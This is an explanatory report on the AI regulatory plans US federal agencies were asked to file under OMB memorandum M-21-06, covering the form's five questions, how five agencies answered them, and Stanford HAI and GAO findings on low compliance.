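# US agency plans for regulating AI under OMB Memorandum M-21-06

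## What agencies had to file, and which agencies had to file it

In November 2020, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-21-06, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2020). OMB told federal agencies to submit a short document, called an agency AI plan, by 17 May 2021. Each plan had to list the laws that let the agency regulate AI in the private sector, the agency's existing rules that hindered AI, and the new rules it was considering. Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022) found that 88% of the agencies it examined had not published a plan.

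OMB is part of the Executive Office of the President. It is known mostly for its work on the federal budget, but it also supervises how agencies carry out the President's policies. Its Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews significant draft regulations before agencies issue them. OMB gives many of its instructions in numbered memoranda to agency heads; M-21-06 was the sixth of fiscal year 2021. These memoranda often give the details of how to carry out an executive order, a written directive from the President to the executive branch. An executive order needs no vote in Congress, but it cannot give an agency a power that Congress has withheld, and a later President can withdraw it.

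### From the executive order to the deadline

President Trump signed Executive Order 13859, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (The White House, 2019), on 11 February 2019. Most of the order is about research budgets, federal data and training, but section 6 covers regulation. It gave OMB 180 days to send all agency heads a memorandum on regulatory and non-regulatory approaches to AI, and on ways to reduce barriers to its use. OMB had to publish a draft for comment before finalizing the memorandum. Within 180 days of the final version, the heads of "implementing agencies that also have regulatory authorities" had to review their authorities relevant to AI and send OMB plans to achieve consistency with the memorandum.

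OMB missed its own date by a wide margin. The 180 days ran out on 10 August 2019, and the public did not see a draft until the following January. The comment period ran from 13 January to 13 March 2020, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. The final memorandum followed on 17 November 2020, some fifteen months late. Since the agencies' clock started only then, the delay also moved their deadline into the next administration. Russell Vought, Trump's budget director, signed the request, and the answers fell due about four months after President Biden took office. (The 180th day was actually Sunday 16 May. OMB set the deadline for the Monday.)

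Agencies faced little legal risk if they missed the deadline. Section 10 of the order includes the usual clause saying that the order creates no right anyone can enforce in court against the government, so a company or advocacy group could not sue under it to see an agency's plan. Any pressure had to come from inside the executive branch, or from Congress and its auditors.

### The policy that the plans had to match

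An agency AI plan was supposed to show consistency with M-21-06, so the memorandum's policy matters to anyone reading or writing one.

The memorandum covers AI that people develop and use outside the federal government. It excludes the government's own use of AI, which OMB addressed in later memoranda. It uses the very broad definition of AI in the defense authorization act for 2019, which includes any artificial system that can learn from experience and improve when exposed to data. But OMB also wrote that the memorandum "focuses on" narrow AI, meaning systems that learn to perform specialized tasks in one domain. OMB's January draft, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2020), had a sentence expressly excluding "strong" or "general" AI, which it described as AI that might be conscious, match people across many domains, or improve its own general abilities.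 OMB removed that sentence from the final text without replacing it. It is therefore unclear how an agency should have treated a general-purpose system, which the definition would cover but the stated focus would not.

OMB said agencies should consider a new regulation only after deciding that federal regulation is necessary, and that not regulating may sometimes be the right way to promote innovation. Agencies "must avoid a precautionary approach" that sets an impossibly high standard for AI. OMB acknowledged that narrow, evidence-based rules against specific risks could help American companies compete. It also said an agency might use its authority against inconsistent or burdensome state rules that prevent a national market, but should consider leaving those rules alone where a uniform national standard is not essential.

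If existing rules suffice, or a new one would cost more than it is worth, an agency can do nothing or turn to non-regulatory tools. OMB listed four:

- policy guidance or testing frameworks for a particular sector
- pilot programs, including waivers and safe harbors that exempt a company from a rule while it tries something out
- voluntary consensus standards, which industry and other interested parties write together
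- voluntary frameworks, such as those for managing cybersecurity or privacy risk

OMB added the last item in the final version. It also strengthened the wording on consensus standards, from "should give a preference" in the draft to "must".

The core of the memorandum is ten principles, which overlap a good deal. The principles on risk assessment, benefits and costs, and flexibility address whether to regulate and how strictly. OMB wanted agencies to compare an AI application with whatever it would replace, since an automated system that makes errors may still make fewer than the people who did the job before, or errors of a different type. Where an application lowers the overall risk, OMB wrote, regulations "presumably should permit that application", a presumption that was not in the draft. An agency that writes a rule should specify the performance it wants and leave the technical design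 to the company, because design rules will go out of date as the technology changes.

The principles on public trust, fairness and non-discrimination, disclosure, and safety and security concern the AI applications themselves. In these principles, OMB gave regulators more room than the memorandum's opening pages suggest. It accepted that agencies may need rules to protect privacy, that AI can produce discriminatory decisions, and that people may need to know when they are dealing with a machine. But OMB usually qualified these points. An agency that worries about bias should also ask whether the application discriminates less than the existing process, and an agency that wants more disclosure should first check whether current law is enough.

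The remaining principles cover public participation, scientific integrity and coordination between agencies. A regulator should give the public ample opportunity to take part in rulemaking, explain the public need for a rule, and work with other agencies so that similar uses of AI get similar treatment. OIRA circulates significant draft rules to every agency with an interest in them.

In *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms*, Brookings called the guidance nuanced and its scope reasonable, but saw cause for concern about its long-term effect on AI regulation.

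Appendix A, a technical guide to rulemaking, raises a concern familiar from AI safety research. OMB warned that when people delegate decisions to AI, the system may pursue its goals in ways that depart from what people originally intended, and so harm privacy, civil rights, security or safety. It reasoned that delegating to other people carries some of the same risks, so existing methods of managing risk still apply, although some kinds of AI may strain them. It recommended matching safeguards to the level of risk. For low-risk applications, disclosure or consumer education may be enough. For higher-risk ones, agencies should consider back-up systems and ways to detect a failure, control the application's capabilities when it happens, and repair it. The form that agencies had to fill in included none of this.

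### The five questions

That form is Appendix B. It has five headings, each above a two-column table for a name or title and a "brief description". The covering text does not quite match the form. Under that text, a plan "must" cover the subjects of the first four headings, but OMB only "requests" the fifth.

Question 1 is about statutory authorities, the powers that acts of Congress give an agency. OMB wanted a list of any statutes that direct or authorize the agency to issue regulations "specifically on the development and use of AI applications". A full answer would cite each statute, say whether it requires or merely permits the agency to make rules, and describe which applications it covers and its limits. The word "specifically" makes it hard to decide whether general laws belong on the list. For example, a law that lets an agency set braking standards for all cars covers a car driven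 by machine learning, but Congress did not write it about AI. An agency that reads the question strictly would leave that law out, and its plan would then omit a power it could already use. The safest course for a drafter is to list both kinds of statute and label them, since the order refers more broadly to authorities "relevant to applications of AI".

Question 2 covers the information the agency already collects from companies. An information collection is a form, survey or reporting duty that an agency imposes on the public, and the Paperwork Reduction Act requires the agency to get OMB's approval for it. OMB asked for the title and control number of each approved collection that relates directly to the design, development, deployment or operation of private-sector AI. A good entry would also identify who has to respond and what they have to report. The entry also covers limits on using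 or sharing the answers. OMB's examples of what might be restricted include confidential business information, personal health information and classified material. An agency that finds it has no such collection learns that it has no regular, approved way to ask companies about their AI.

For question 3, "AI use case priorities", agencies had to list AI applications within their regulatory authorities, meaning products and services that other people build or use. This list is separate from the AI use case inventory, the public list of an agency's own AI systems that Executive Order 13960 required from December 2020. The instruction under the heading on its own covers every application the agency can regulate, but the covering text narrows this to "high-priority" ones that emerge from talks with stakeholders. A complete answer would therefore describe what each application does, which authority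 covers it, whom the agency consulted and why it ranks above others.

Question 4 concerns barriers, and agencies were again to draw on consultation in answering it. The covering text refers to regulatory barriers, but the form includes any process, policy or regulation that inhibits the development or commercialization of AI. An agency would need to identify the particular provision and explain how it creates a barrier. For example, a rule that a human operator must be present might block a product that has no operator. It would also help to say who raised the complaint and whether the agency agrees, because some rules create barriers on purpose, and OMB did not ask agencies to separate those from rules that are out of date.

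Question 5 covers regulatory actions that an agency is planning or considering. OMB asked the agency to describe each action and explain, "to the extent possible", how it had considered the memorandum's principles. OMB asked directly about consistency with M-21-06 only in this question, although achieving consistency was the stated purpose of the plans. An agency with no such actions could leave the table empty and never mention the principles.

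The form has a table for rules that hinder AI but none for harms that existing rules don't cover. It also has no space for explaining an empty answer, so a reader cannot easily tell whether an agency searched its statutes and found nothing or did not search. OMB set no date for updating the plans, so each plan describes an agency's position only at the time of filing, which was spring 2021 if the agency was on time.

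### Sending the plan and posting it

Agencies had to email their finished plans to OIRA, at an address OMB had set up for the purpose, and post them on their own websites. The public had to be able to reach each plan at the path "/guidance" on the agency's site, either on that page or through a redirect from it.

Section 6 of the executive order requires agencies to submit their plans to OMB, but the requirement to post them online comes from OMB's final memorandum. OMB added it to inform the public of what each agency was doing and planning. The January draft had only a placeholder for an email address. An agency could therefore comply with the order by submitting a plan and still break OMB's rule by not posting it. M-21-06 did not commit OMB to publishing the plans it received, so people outside the government could not tell such an agency from one that never wrote a plan. A missing web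 page is good evidence that an agency did not post a plan, but weaker evidence that it never wrote one.

### Which agencies counted

OMB addressed M-21-06 to the heads of all executive departments and agencies, expressly including independent regulatory agencies, which are listed in statute and include the Federal Trade Commission. All of them were to take account of the principles, but only "implementing agencies with regulatory authorities" had to file a plan. An agency had to meet both parts of that description.

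Section 3 of the order defines implementing agencies as those that conduct foundational AI research, develop and deploy AI, provide educational grants, "and regulate and provide guidance" for AI applications. The drafters probably did not mean that an agency must do all of these, although the "and" would require it if read literally. Elsewhere in the order, the White House gave separate duties to implementing agencies that "also" fund research, provide educational grants or have regulatory authorities, and the "also" would be pointless if every implementing agency did all of these things. The definition covers agencies "as determined by the co-chairs" of the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, so the list alone does not settle which agencies are included.

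This committee is part of the National Science and Technology Council, a cabinet-level body that coordinates science policy. The director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) is one co-chair, and the other seat rotates each year among the Department of Commerce, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy, as GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains. The co-chairs published no list of implementing agencies. When the auditors asked, OSTP told GAO that it had designated 14 of the 23 large civilian agencies in the audit:

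- twelve cabinet departments: State, the Treasury, Justice, the Interior, Agriculture, Commerce, Transportation, Energy, Education, Veterans Affairs, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services
- the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA)
- the National Science Foundation

Either OSTP had not notified these agencies, or no record of the notice survived. One agency told the auditors that it was "likely" an implementing agency, another said that it "appears to be" one, and two did not know whether they were.

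OSTP argued that the implementing agencies were simply the members of the Select Committee, that these agencies knew they were members, and that the order did not require OSTP to notify anyone. GAO agreed that the order did not require notice. It rejected the argument about membership because the order defines implementing agencies by what they do and by a determination of the co-chairs, and does not mention membership. GAO seems right, since the committee mainly coordinates research and membership is therefore a poor guide to which agencies regulate. Its members include NASA and the National Science Foundation but not the Department of Labor or the Environmental Protection Agency, which issue rules for workplaces and industry. GAO recommended that OSTP send agencies a list of those covered by M-21-06. As of July 2025, according to GAO, OSTP had not done so.

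"Regulatory authorities" is no clearer, because neither the White House nor OMB defined the term. It could mean any power to issue rules, which nearly every department has. It could also mean only powers that happen to cover AI applications, or only those that Congress granted with AI in mind. Agencies decided for themselves which meaning to use, though the broadest would require most of the government to file and the narrowest almost none of it. The Treasury, for example, writes the country's tax regulations but told GAO that it had no regulatory authorities over applications of AI.

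OMB addressed the memorandum to independent regulators, among others, but the only one in GAO's audit, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, was not among the agencies OSTP said it had designated. The audit did not cover the Federal Trade Commission or the other independent regulators, and without a published list, they could not look up whether they had to send OMB a plan.

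## How five agencies answered the five questions

Five agencies posted a response to M-21-06: the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the Agency for International Development (USAID) and the Department of Energy. Only HHS named any statutes, and its plan had 69 entries across the five questions. OSTP later told GAO which agencies it had designated, and EPA and USAID were not among them, so they may not have had to respond.

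The table gives the answers on statutes, AI applications and barriers. The figures for HHS and VA come from an appendix to the Stanford HAI paper, which also treats Energy's response as "none".

| Agency | Statutes | AI applications | Barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHS | 11 | 12 | 10 |
| VA | None | 14 | 3 |
| EPA | No "explicit" authority | None identified | None identified |
| USAID | None | None | None known |
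| Energy | None | None | None |

### The two plans with entries

HHS listed 11 statutes, two of which give it only indirect authority over AI, as well as 32 information collections and four planned regulatory actions. It found more barriers than any other agency, and more than four years later HHS (2025) asked for public comment on barriers.

The length of each list depends partly on the size of the department. HHS includes the agency that runs Medicare, the office that enforces federal health privacy rules, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices. Each works under its own statutes and issues its own forms. OMB also gives every information collection a separate control number, so a department that splits its paperwork into many forms will have a longer list than one that asks the same questions on a few.

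Stanford HAI linked the detail in HHS's plan to work the department had already done. HHS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy*, published in January 2021, four months before the deadline, provided for an AI council and a community of practice and included a section on responding to AI in the wider health system. An AI council gives a department people to consult about a request like OMB's. But earlier work can't be the whole explanation, because Energy had had an AI office since 2019 and posted a single sentence.

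VA's answers are harder to reconcile. It named no statutes but listed 14 applications, though OMB had asked only for applications within an agency's regulatory authorities. If VA has no power to regulate AI, it had no such applications to list. VA runs hospitals and clinics, so it may have listed AI that it used itself or wanted to buy. This would be an easy mistake, because the entries in the separate inventory of an agency's own AI were also called "use cases". VA's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* page lists the inventory and the M-21-06 plan a few lines apart.

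Another possibility is that VA read question 1 strictly and question 3 loosely. It does have rules that affect private companies, such as those for lenders who make VA-guaranteed home loans, and a lender may use AI to assess borrowers.

All three barriers VA listed were privacy laws. These laws can slow AI development, since a company that wants to train a model on veterans' medical records needs a lawful way to get them. But Congress passed these laws to restrict the sharing of records, and VA can't repeal them. An entry like this shows OMB that a law can hinder AI development. To show that the law needs changing, VA would also have to explain which projects the law had stopped and whether records with the names removed would have worked just as well.

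### The three plans without entries

EPA wrote that it had "no explicit statutory authority" to issue regulations on AI, no information collections about private-sector AI and no planned AI rules. It had not identified any barriers either. Most of its plan is the answer to question 3, where EPA said it had not identified any AI applications outside the federal government within its regulatory authority. It then described its own activities, including research grants and a computational toxicology center that works with hundreds of people from more than 50 organizations. EPA also mentioned a National Academies committee on emerging science and a 2020 webinar on using predictive analytics to decide which sites to inspect.

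None of this is about regulating AI, although parts of it come close. For example, EPA was interested in AI that mimics human behavior to help estimate people's exposure to chemicals and pesticides. EPA also decides what safety data a pesticide maker must submit, so a company that wants to replace an animal test with a machine learning model's prediction needs EPA to accept the prediction. This is a private use of AI that EPA has the authority to control.

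An older example is EPA's 2009 specification for systems that calculate a plant's emissions from data such as temperature and fuel flow instead of measuring them at the stack. Some of these systems use neural networks. EPA could have listed either application under question 3, whatever it thought about question 1.

In answer to question 5, EPA added that it had begun work on AI strategies, starting with technical architecture and internal governance. It listed the ten principles of M-21-06 and planned to incorporate them later, but did not explain how any of them would apply because it was not planning any rules.

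USAID, which ran most US foreign aid until 2025, filled in OMB's form with one sentence under each heading. It reported that no statutes "direct or authorize us to regulate AI", and that it had collected no information on private-sector AI, knew of no use cases or barriers, and was not planning any rules (USAID 2022). The plan's file name includes the date 12 May 2021, so USAID probably finished it five days before the deadline.

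Despite these answers, USAID was interested in AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2022), which came out about a year after the deadline, runs to more than 30 pages. But the agency mostly paid for projects abroad, and its regulations mainly concerned the contractors and charities that received its money, so it had little reason to regulate how American companies develop AI.

Energy's response is the shortest. The Department of Energy's *M-21-06* (2021) is a web page dated 15 August 2021, 90 days after the deadline. The department wrote that it "has no information in response to" the memorandum. Stanford HAI recorded this as "none" for each of the five questions, which is reasonable for a table but looks more definite than the department's wording. Energy may have checked its statutes and found nothing relevant, or nobody in the department may have sent answers to the person writing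 the page.

The Department of Energy does regulate private companies. For example, it sets efficiency standards for household appliances, some of which now have controls that learn from how people use them. The department may have had a good reason to leave these out of its plan, but it did not give one.

### Whether a statute has to mention AI

Much of the difference between HHS's and EPA's answers comes from how they read the word "specifically" in question 1. EPA counted only statutes that explicitly provide for regulating AI, while HHS also counted general statutes, which cover a type of product or harm regardless of the technology a company uses.

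A general statute can give an agency a good deal of control over AI. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, FDA regulates some health care AI as medical devices (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, 2026). Whether a product is a device depends largely on its intended purpose, such as diagnosing disease, so software for finding tumors in scans can be a device whether or not it uses machine learning. In 2016 Congress excluded software for administrative support, such as software that only schedules appointments.

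The Federal Trade Commission also relies on a general law. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Current Regulatory Landscape of AI in Public Health & Health Care* (2023) lists the commission among the agencies with an important role in overseeing health AI. The commission's power over unfair or deceptive business practices applies to a company that makes false claims about an AI product, as it does to any other seller.

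The narrow reading fits the wording of question 1 better, because the word "specifically" adds nothing if general statutes count. A narrow answer also lets Congress see that it has not given an agency any power over AI as such, and decide whether to do so. Nearly every law on fraud, discrimination or workplace safety applies to some use of AI, so a list that included them all would be too long to be of much use.

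Agency lawyers have another reason to be careful, because an agency that tells OMB an old statute covers AI may have to defend that view in court. That risk grew after the plans were due, when the Supreme Court held in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it claims a power of great economic and political significance.

The broad reading seems better overall. It fits the wider wording of the executive order, and the rest of the form makes more sense this way. Congress had passed very few laws on regulating private-sector AI by 2021, so on the narrow reading almost every agency would have left question 1 empty, and most would then have had no applications or barriers within their authority to report. OMB is unlikely to have designed a five-part form that most agencies would leave largely blank.

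The broad reading is also more useful to companies. A company that makes an AI product needs to know which rules apply to it, whether or not Congress was thinking of AI when it passed the law.

A narrow answer also creates legal risk. If EPA ever tried to regulate an AI product, the company could quote the words "no explicit statutory authority" against the agency, even though EPA left open whether it had less explicit authority. USAID was clearer, writing under question 3 that it "does not have regulatory authority involving AI applications", which rules out general powers as well.

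A narrow "none" is evidence about what Congress has done, but it is little help in working out which existing rules an AI developer has to follow. A broad list shows which laws an agency thinks it could use, but not whether it has ever used them on AI or whether a court would agree that it can.

The main problem for a drafter who chooses the broad reading is deciding which general statutes to include. One workable test is to include a statute only if the agency could use it to issue a rule that changes how a company builds, tests, sells or uses an AI product. The drafter can then mark the statutes that are only indirectly connected with AI, such as two of HHS's.

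### A reconstruction: automated vehicles

The Department of Transportation published no plan, but it had more to report than most agencies. The entries below reconstruct what it could have written about automated vehicles in May 2021.

| Question | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Statutes | None | National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which requires the department to set vehicle safety standards |
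| 3. AI applications | None, as no statute specifically covers them | Automated driving systems in cars, trucks and delivery vehicles |
| 4. Barriers | None within an AI-specific authority | Safety standards that assume a human driver, such as the requirement for a brake pedal |
| 5. Planned actions | Unclear | Notice of December 2020 on a safety framework for automated driving; proposal of March 2020 on crash protection |

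Congress passed the vehicle safety act, now chapter 301 of title 49 of the US Code, in 1966. Section 30111 requires the Department of Transportation to set motor vehicle safety standards that are practicable, meet the need for safety and use objective terms. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the department, sets these standards. The section does not mention AI. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill on automated vehicles, the SELF DRIVE Act, but it never became law. A drafter who read the word "specifically" in the question literally would therefore have answered "none".

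On the broad reading, the act clearly belongs on the list, because a car driven by software is still a motor vehicle. A good entry would also describe the limits of NHTSA's power. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA does not approve a model before it goes on sale. The requirement for objective terms is also a serious constraint, because NHTSA needs tests that give the same result each time. Such tests are fairly easy to design for brakes, but much harder for software that has to deal with whatever happens on the road.

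The barriers would be easy to identify. NHTSA's brake standard for cars, for example, requires a foot control, so a company that wants to sell a car without pedals needs an exemption or a change to the standard. NHTSA had already exempted the company Nuro from other standards in February 2020, allowing it to build a small delivery vehicle without mirrors or an ordinary windshield.

Question 5 shows the weakness of the narrow reading. On 3 December 2020, 16 days after OMB issued M-21-06, NHTSA published an advance notice of proposed rulemaking called *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety*. An advance notice comes before a proposed rule and usually contains no draft text. NHTSA asked the public how it should assess four functions of a driving system:

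- sensing, which gathers data about the surroundings
- perception, which interprets the data
- planning, which chooses a route and the next maneuver
- control, which steers, brakes and accelerates

NHTSA was considering options ranging from guidance and consumer information to mandatory disclosure and new safety standards. In March 2020, it had proposed adapting its crash protection standards to vehicles without manual controls, and it finished that rule two years later.

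Both rulemakings belong under question 5, but NHTSA relied on the 1966 act for both. A drafter who read the statutes question narrowly would have to either write "none" under statutes and then describe two actions with no apparent legal basis, or omit the actions and mislead OMB about the department's work.

The answer to Question 2 depends more on when the plan was filed. On 29 June 2021, six weeks after the plans were due, NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. A plan filed on time would not have included this order.

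### Telling a considered "none" from an empty form

An agency with nothing to report may still have done the work. The best evidence that it did is an explanation of how it interpreted the question and what it looked at before answering. EPA partly explained its answer by using the word "explicit", which lets a reader see what kind of statute it had left out. USAID gave no reasons, but its answers are believable because it did not regulate the AI industry. Energy also gave no reasons, but it does regulate private companies, so its response needs more explanation than USAID's.

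An agency that says it is "not aware" of any barriers has not claimed that there are none. OMB wanted agencies to draw on talks with stakeholders for this answer, but USAID did not mention any. EPA named many of the groups it worked with and promised to continue its outreach to identify barriers, but it did not say whether anyone had asked these groups about EPA's rules.

A plan's answers should also be consistent with each other. VA's plan lists no statutes but 14 applications, which suggests that the drafters understood the questions in different ways or that different offices filled in different parts. A reader would need to ask VA what it meant by "none" before relying on that answer.

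Readers can compare an agency's answer to question 2 with the searchable list of approved information collections on OMB's regulatory review website. They can check its answer to question 5 against the Unified Agenda, a list of rules agencies are working on that the government publishes twice a year. An agency that listed an AI rule there but answered "none" either made a mistake or read the question very narrowly.

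An agency can save readers most of this trouble in a few lines. Under question 1, for example, it could write: "No statute we administer mentions AI. Our lawyers reviewed the four statutes under which we issue rules. One would let us regulate products that contain AI, but we have not used it for that purpose." The agency would also need to name the four statutes so readers who disagree with its lawyers can look them up.

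## How many agencies complied, and how that was measured

Stanford researchers looked online for agencies' AI plans in late 2022 and found responses from 5 of 41 agencies. GAO asked agencies directly and found that by September 2023, only 2 of the 6 that claimed regulatory authority over AI had written a plan. HHS is the only agency that both counted as complying.

### The Stanford count

In the Stanford HAI paper, published on 20 December 2022, Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho examined how fully the government had carried out two executive orders and a 2020 law on AI. The agency AI plans were only part of their work. Using public sources, they could confirm implementation of fewer than 40% of all the requirements. Roughly half or more of agencies had also failed to file the separate inventory of their own AI.

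The researchers had no official list of the agencies that owed a plan, so they drew up their own list of 41 that probably did. It contains all 15 executive departments, 19 independent regulatory agencies and 7 others, including EPA, USAID and some White House offices. They searched for plans in four ways, which makes it less likely that they missed one at an unusual address. They stopped searching on 23 November 2022, eighteen months after the deadline.

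The search found no plans from 36 agencies (88%). These include the Department of Transportation and the Federal Trade Commission, which clearly deal with private-sector AI, as well as the Departments of Commerce and Homeland Security.

The rate depends on which agencies belong on the list. This table recalculates it for several groups, using Stanford's results.

| Group | Agencies | Responses found | Share missing |
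|---|---|---|---|
| All agencies examined | 41 | 5 | 88% |
| Executive departments | 15 | 3 | 80% |
| Independent regulatory agencies | 19 | 0 | 100% |
| Other agencies | 7 | 2 | 71% |
| All except the five "others" that posted nothing | 36 | 5 | 86% |
| All except independent regulatory agencies | 22 | 5 | 77% |
| Departments that OSTP said it had designated | 12 | 3 | 75% |

Excluding the White House offices would barely change the result. They are the easiest entries to object to, because they mostly advise the President and have little to do with regulating companies. But EPA and USAID were the two "other" agencies that responded, so at most five entries can be White House offices that posted nothing. Removing all five lowers the share that posted nothing only from 88% to 86%.

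Whether to count the 19 independent regulators matters more. If OSTP was right that only members of the Select Committee on AI counted as implementing agencies, probably few or none of the 19 had to file, and it is unfair to count them as failures. Without them, the share of agencies with no posted response is 77%. The researchers could not have known OSTP's view in 2022, and OMB had addressed the memorandum to independent regulators as well. At least seven in ten agencies had no posted response under every version of the list.

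A stricter count would include only agencies that named a law letting them regulate AI. Only HHS did, which is 1 of 41, or about 2%. This figure measures how much the public learned from the exercise, but it is a poor measure of compliance because an agency with no such law complies by writing "none". Stanford's summary confuses the two measures when it describes the 88% as agencies that failed to provide plans "that identify regulatory authorities".

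The researchers could see only the plans that agencies had posted, which is the study's main limitation. They counted a plan as missing if an agency sent it to OIRA but never put it online, or posted it in 2021 and removed it before the search. The 88% is therefore a good estimate of the share of agencies that failed to inform the public, but an upper estimate of the share that wrote no plan. OIRA could check which agencies submitted plans, and anyone can request the plans from OMB under the Freedom of Information Act.

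### The GAO audit

GAO had a better chance of finding unpublished plans because its auditors could ask for documents and interview officials. They worked from April 2022 to December 2023 and covered 23 large civilian agencies. The audit excluded the Department of Defense and nearly all the independent regulators.

Most of the audit is about how agencies use AI themselves, so its best-known results are a poor measure of compliance with the plan requirement. GAO found that 10 of the 23 agencies had met every AI requirement that applied to them, including the Departments of Labor and State, although neither had filed an agency AI plan. Both had told GAO they had no regulatory authority over AI, and GAO marked the plan requirement as not applicable.

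Six implementing agencies told GAO that they had regulatory authority over AI applications, and another 16 agencies said that they did not. Of the six, HHS and the Department of Justice had developed plans by September 2023, while Agriculture, Homeland Security, the Interior and Transportation had not.

Combining the two studies gives a clearer picture of the twelve departments for which Stanford found no plan.

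| Position by September 2023, according to GAO | Departments |
|---|---|
| Had developed a plan | Justice |
| Claimed authority over AI but had no plan | Agriculture, Homeland Security, the Interior, Transportation |
| Reported no authority over AI | Commerce, Education, Housing and Urban Development, Labor, State, the Treasury |
| Outside the audit | Defense |

Justice may be an example of the gap in Stanford's method. It could have sent OIRA a plan without posting it, or written one in the ten months between the end of Stanford's search and GAO's cut-off. The researchers may also have missed a plan that was online. GAO did not give the plan's date or say where to find it. GAO's summary of M-21-06's requirements left out the duty to post, so it could count an agency as fully compliant even if nobody outside the government had seen its plan.

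If the departments described their own powers to GAO accurately, only four of the twelve clearly owed a plan and lacked one. GAO did not check their answers against the statutes, and some are hard to believe. Commerce reported no regulatory authority over AI applications, but in January 2020 it had begun to require licenses to export certain software that trains neural networks to analyze satellite images. It may have thought that export controls fell outside the memorandum. The Department of Housing and Urban Development enforces the Fair Housing Act, which applies to a landlord who uses an algorithm to help reject tenants. Both departments could defend their answers on a narrow reading of "regulatory authorities".

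The 16 agencies also include four of Stanford's five successes: VA, Energy, EPA and USAID. According to the text of GAO's report, none of the four had to file, but its table of results lists Energy and USAID as having fully met the requirement and VA and EPA as not subject to it. After seeing a draft, USAID told GAO that it did not regulate AI. GAO changed the report in response but may have forgotten to update the table. The text, which gives two plans from six agencies, is the better source for a compliance rate from this audit.

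### What GAO recommended

Five of GAO's 35 recommendations concern M-21-06. GAO asked OSTP to clarify which agencies the memorandum covers, and asked the departments of Agriculture, Homeland Security, the Interior and Transportation to review their authorities over AI and send OMB a plan. The four departments agreed, but OSTP did not. GAO tracks the responses on its website, where the notes on these five date from 2024.

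| Agency | Status | Latest note |
|---|---|---|
| OSTP | Open | No update by July 2024 |
| Agriculture | Open | In March 2024, expected to finish by 1 December 2024 |
| Homeland Security | Open | In June 2024, expected to finish by 31 December 2024 |
| The Interior | Open | In May 2024, expected to finish by 1 December 2024 |
| Transportation | Closed as implemented | Sent its plan to OMB in April 2024 |

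Transportation's plan reached OMB almost three years late. Homeland Security first promised to finish by July 2024, then postponed to December. The notes do not show whether Homeland Security, Agriculture or the Interior met their December dates, so the "open" status of any of them may be out of date.

GAO closed the Transportation recommendation after seeing evidence that the department had reviewed its authorities and submitted the plan. GAO added that the department had increased its "transparency with the public", but did not mention a published plan. The recommendation had asked only for a submission to OMB, so a department can satisfy it and still be missing from a count like Stanford's.

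### Why so few agencies filed

The explanation with the most direct evidence is that agencies did not know whether the duty applied to them. Some told GAO so, but it is unclear how many were in this position. GAO wrote that six of eight agencies had reported being implementing agencies, then described the doubts of "one of the five" and of three more. These numbers are inconsistent, possibly because GAO revised the list of agencies late in the audit.

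Uncertainty about coverage also doesn't explain the clearest cases. The four departments without plans all told GAO that they had authority over AI, and none attributed the delay to doubts about coverage. EPA and USAID responded even though OSTP had not designated them. Unclear coverage is a more convincing explanation for the independent regulators and the agencies that decided they had no authority.

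Some agencies also seem to have misunderstood what the plan was about. Agriculture explained that its AI work was largely internal and took place in a research setting, but M-21-06 concerns AI in the private sector, not an agency's own AI. Interior seems to have made a similar mistake as late as May 2024, when it promised to identify the authorities most relevant to its own "implementation and usage of AI". The same misunderstanding may explain VA's list of 14 applications.

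The mistake was easy to make because President Trump signed the order on agencies' own use of AI 16 days after OMB issued M-21-06. Even GAO, when describing its method, listed the duty to write these plans among the requirements for agencies "managing their own use of AI".

Stanford HAI blamed a lack of leadership, resources and expertise. It inferred this mainly from how much was missing, but other causes could also produce a low compliance rate. The evidence is stronger for some of the three causes than for others.

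Interior was the only one of the four departments to tell GAO that resource constraints had held it back. A thorough review of statutes takes lawyers' time, particularly in a department with many bureaus that each work under their own laws. But an agency with little to report could respond with very little work; Energy posted one sentence. A lack of resources can explain why an agency did not do a thorough review, but hardly why it posted nothing.

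The strongest evidence about leadership concerns the White House. OSTP had not told agencies which of them M-21-06 covered. Congress had required OMB to issue guidance on the government's own use of AI by September 2021, but OMB did not publish a draft until November 2023. Homeland Security set up a working group but could not tell GAO when it would finish, which suggests that nobody senior was pressing for the plan.

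A lack of expertise is the weakest explanation for noncompliance. None of the four departments told GAO that it lacked people who understood AI. Most of the form requires knowledge of the agency's own statutes, paperwork and planned rules, which its lawyers and regulatory staff already have. Some technical knowledge would help with the question about AI applications.

A later comparison also suggests that many agencies could have produced a short AI document in 2021 if they had known it was required and someone had insisted on it. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, published in January 2025, found that 86% of large agencies had filed compliance plans, or statements about whether they used AI, under a 2024 OMB memorandum on their own AI. It gave a figure of 12% for the agency AI plans. That figure matches the 5 of 41 from 2022 and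 appears to be the same count, so it does not confirm the earlier result. The gap between 12% and 86% is large enough to be informative, even though the groups of agencies differ and it is easier for an agency to describe its own systems than to search its statutes for powers over other people's.

Agencies faced no visible penalty for ignoring M-21-06, and OMB did not publish a list of late agencies. No official told GAO that this was why a plan was missing, though few would admit it. Pressure from GAO's audit may have helped, since Transportation submitted its plan four months after GAO published its report and the other three departments set target dates. But Transportation had told the auditors in 2023 that its plan was already under interagency review, so it might have finished around then anyway. GAO cannot force an agency to act on a recommendation, and its attention seems to have led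 to target dates more reliably than to finished plans.

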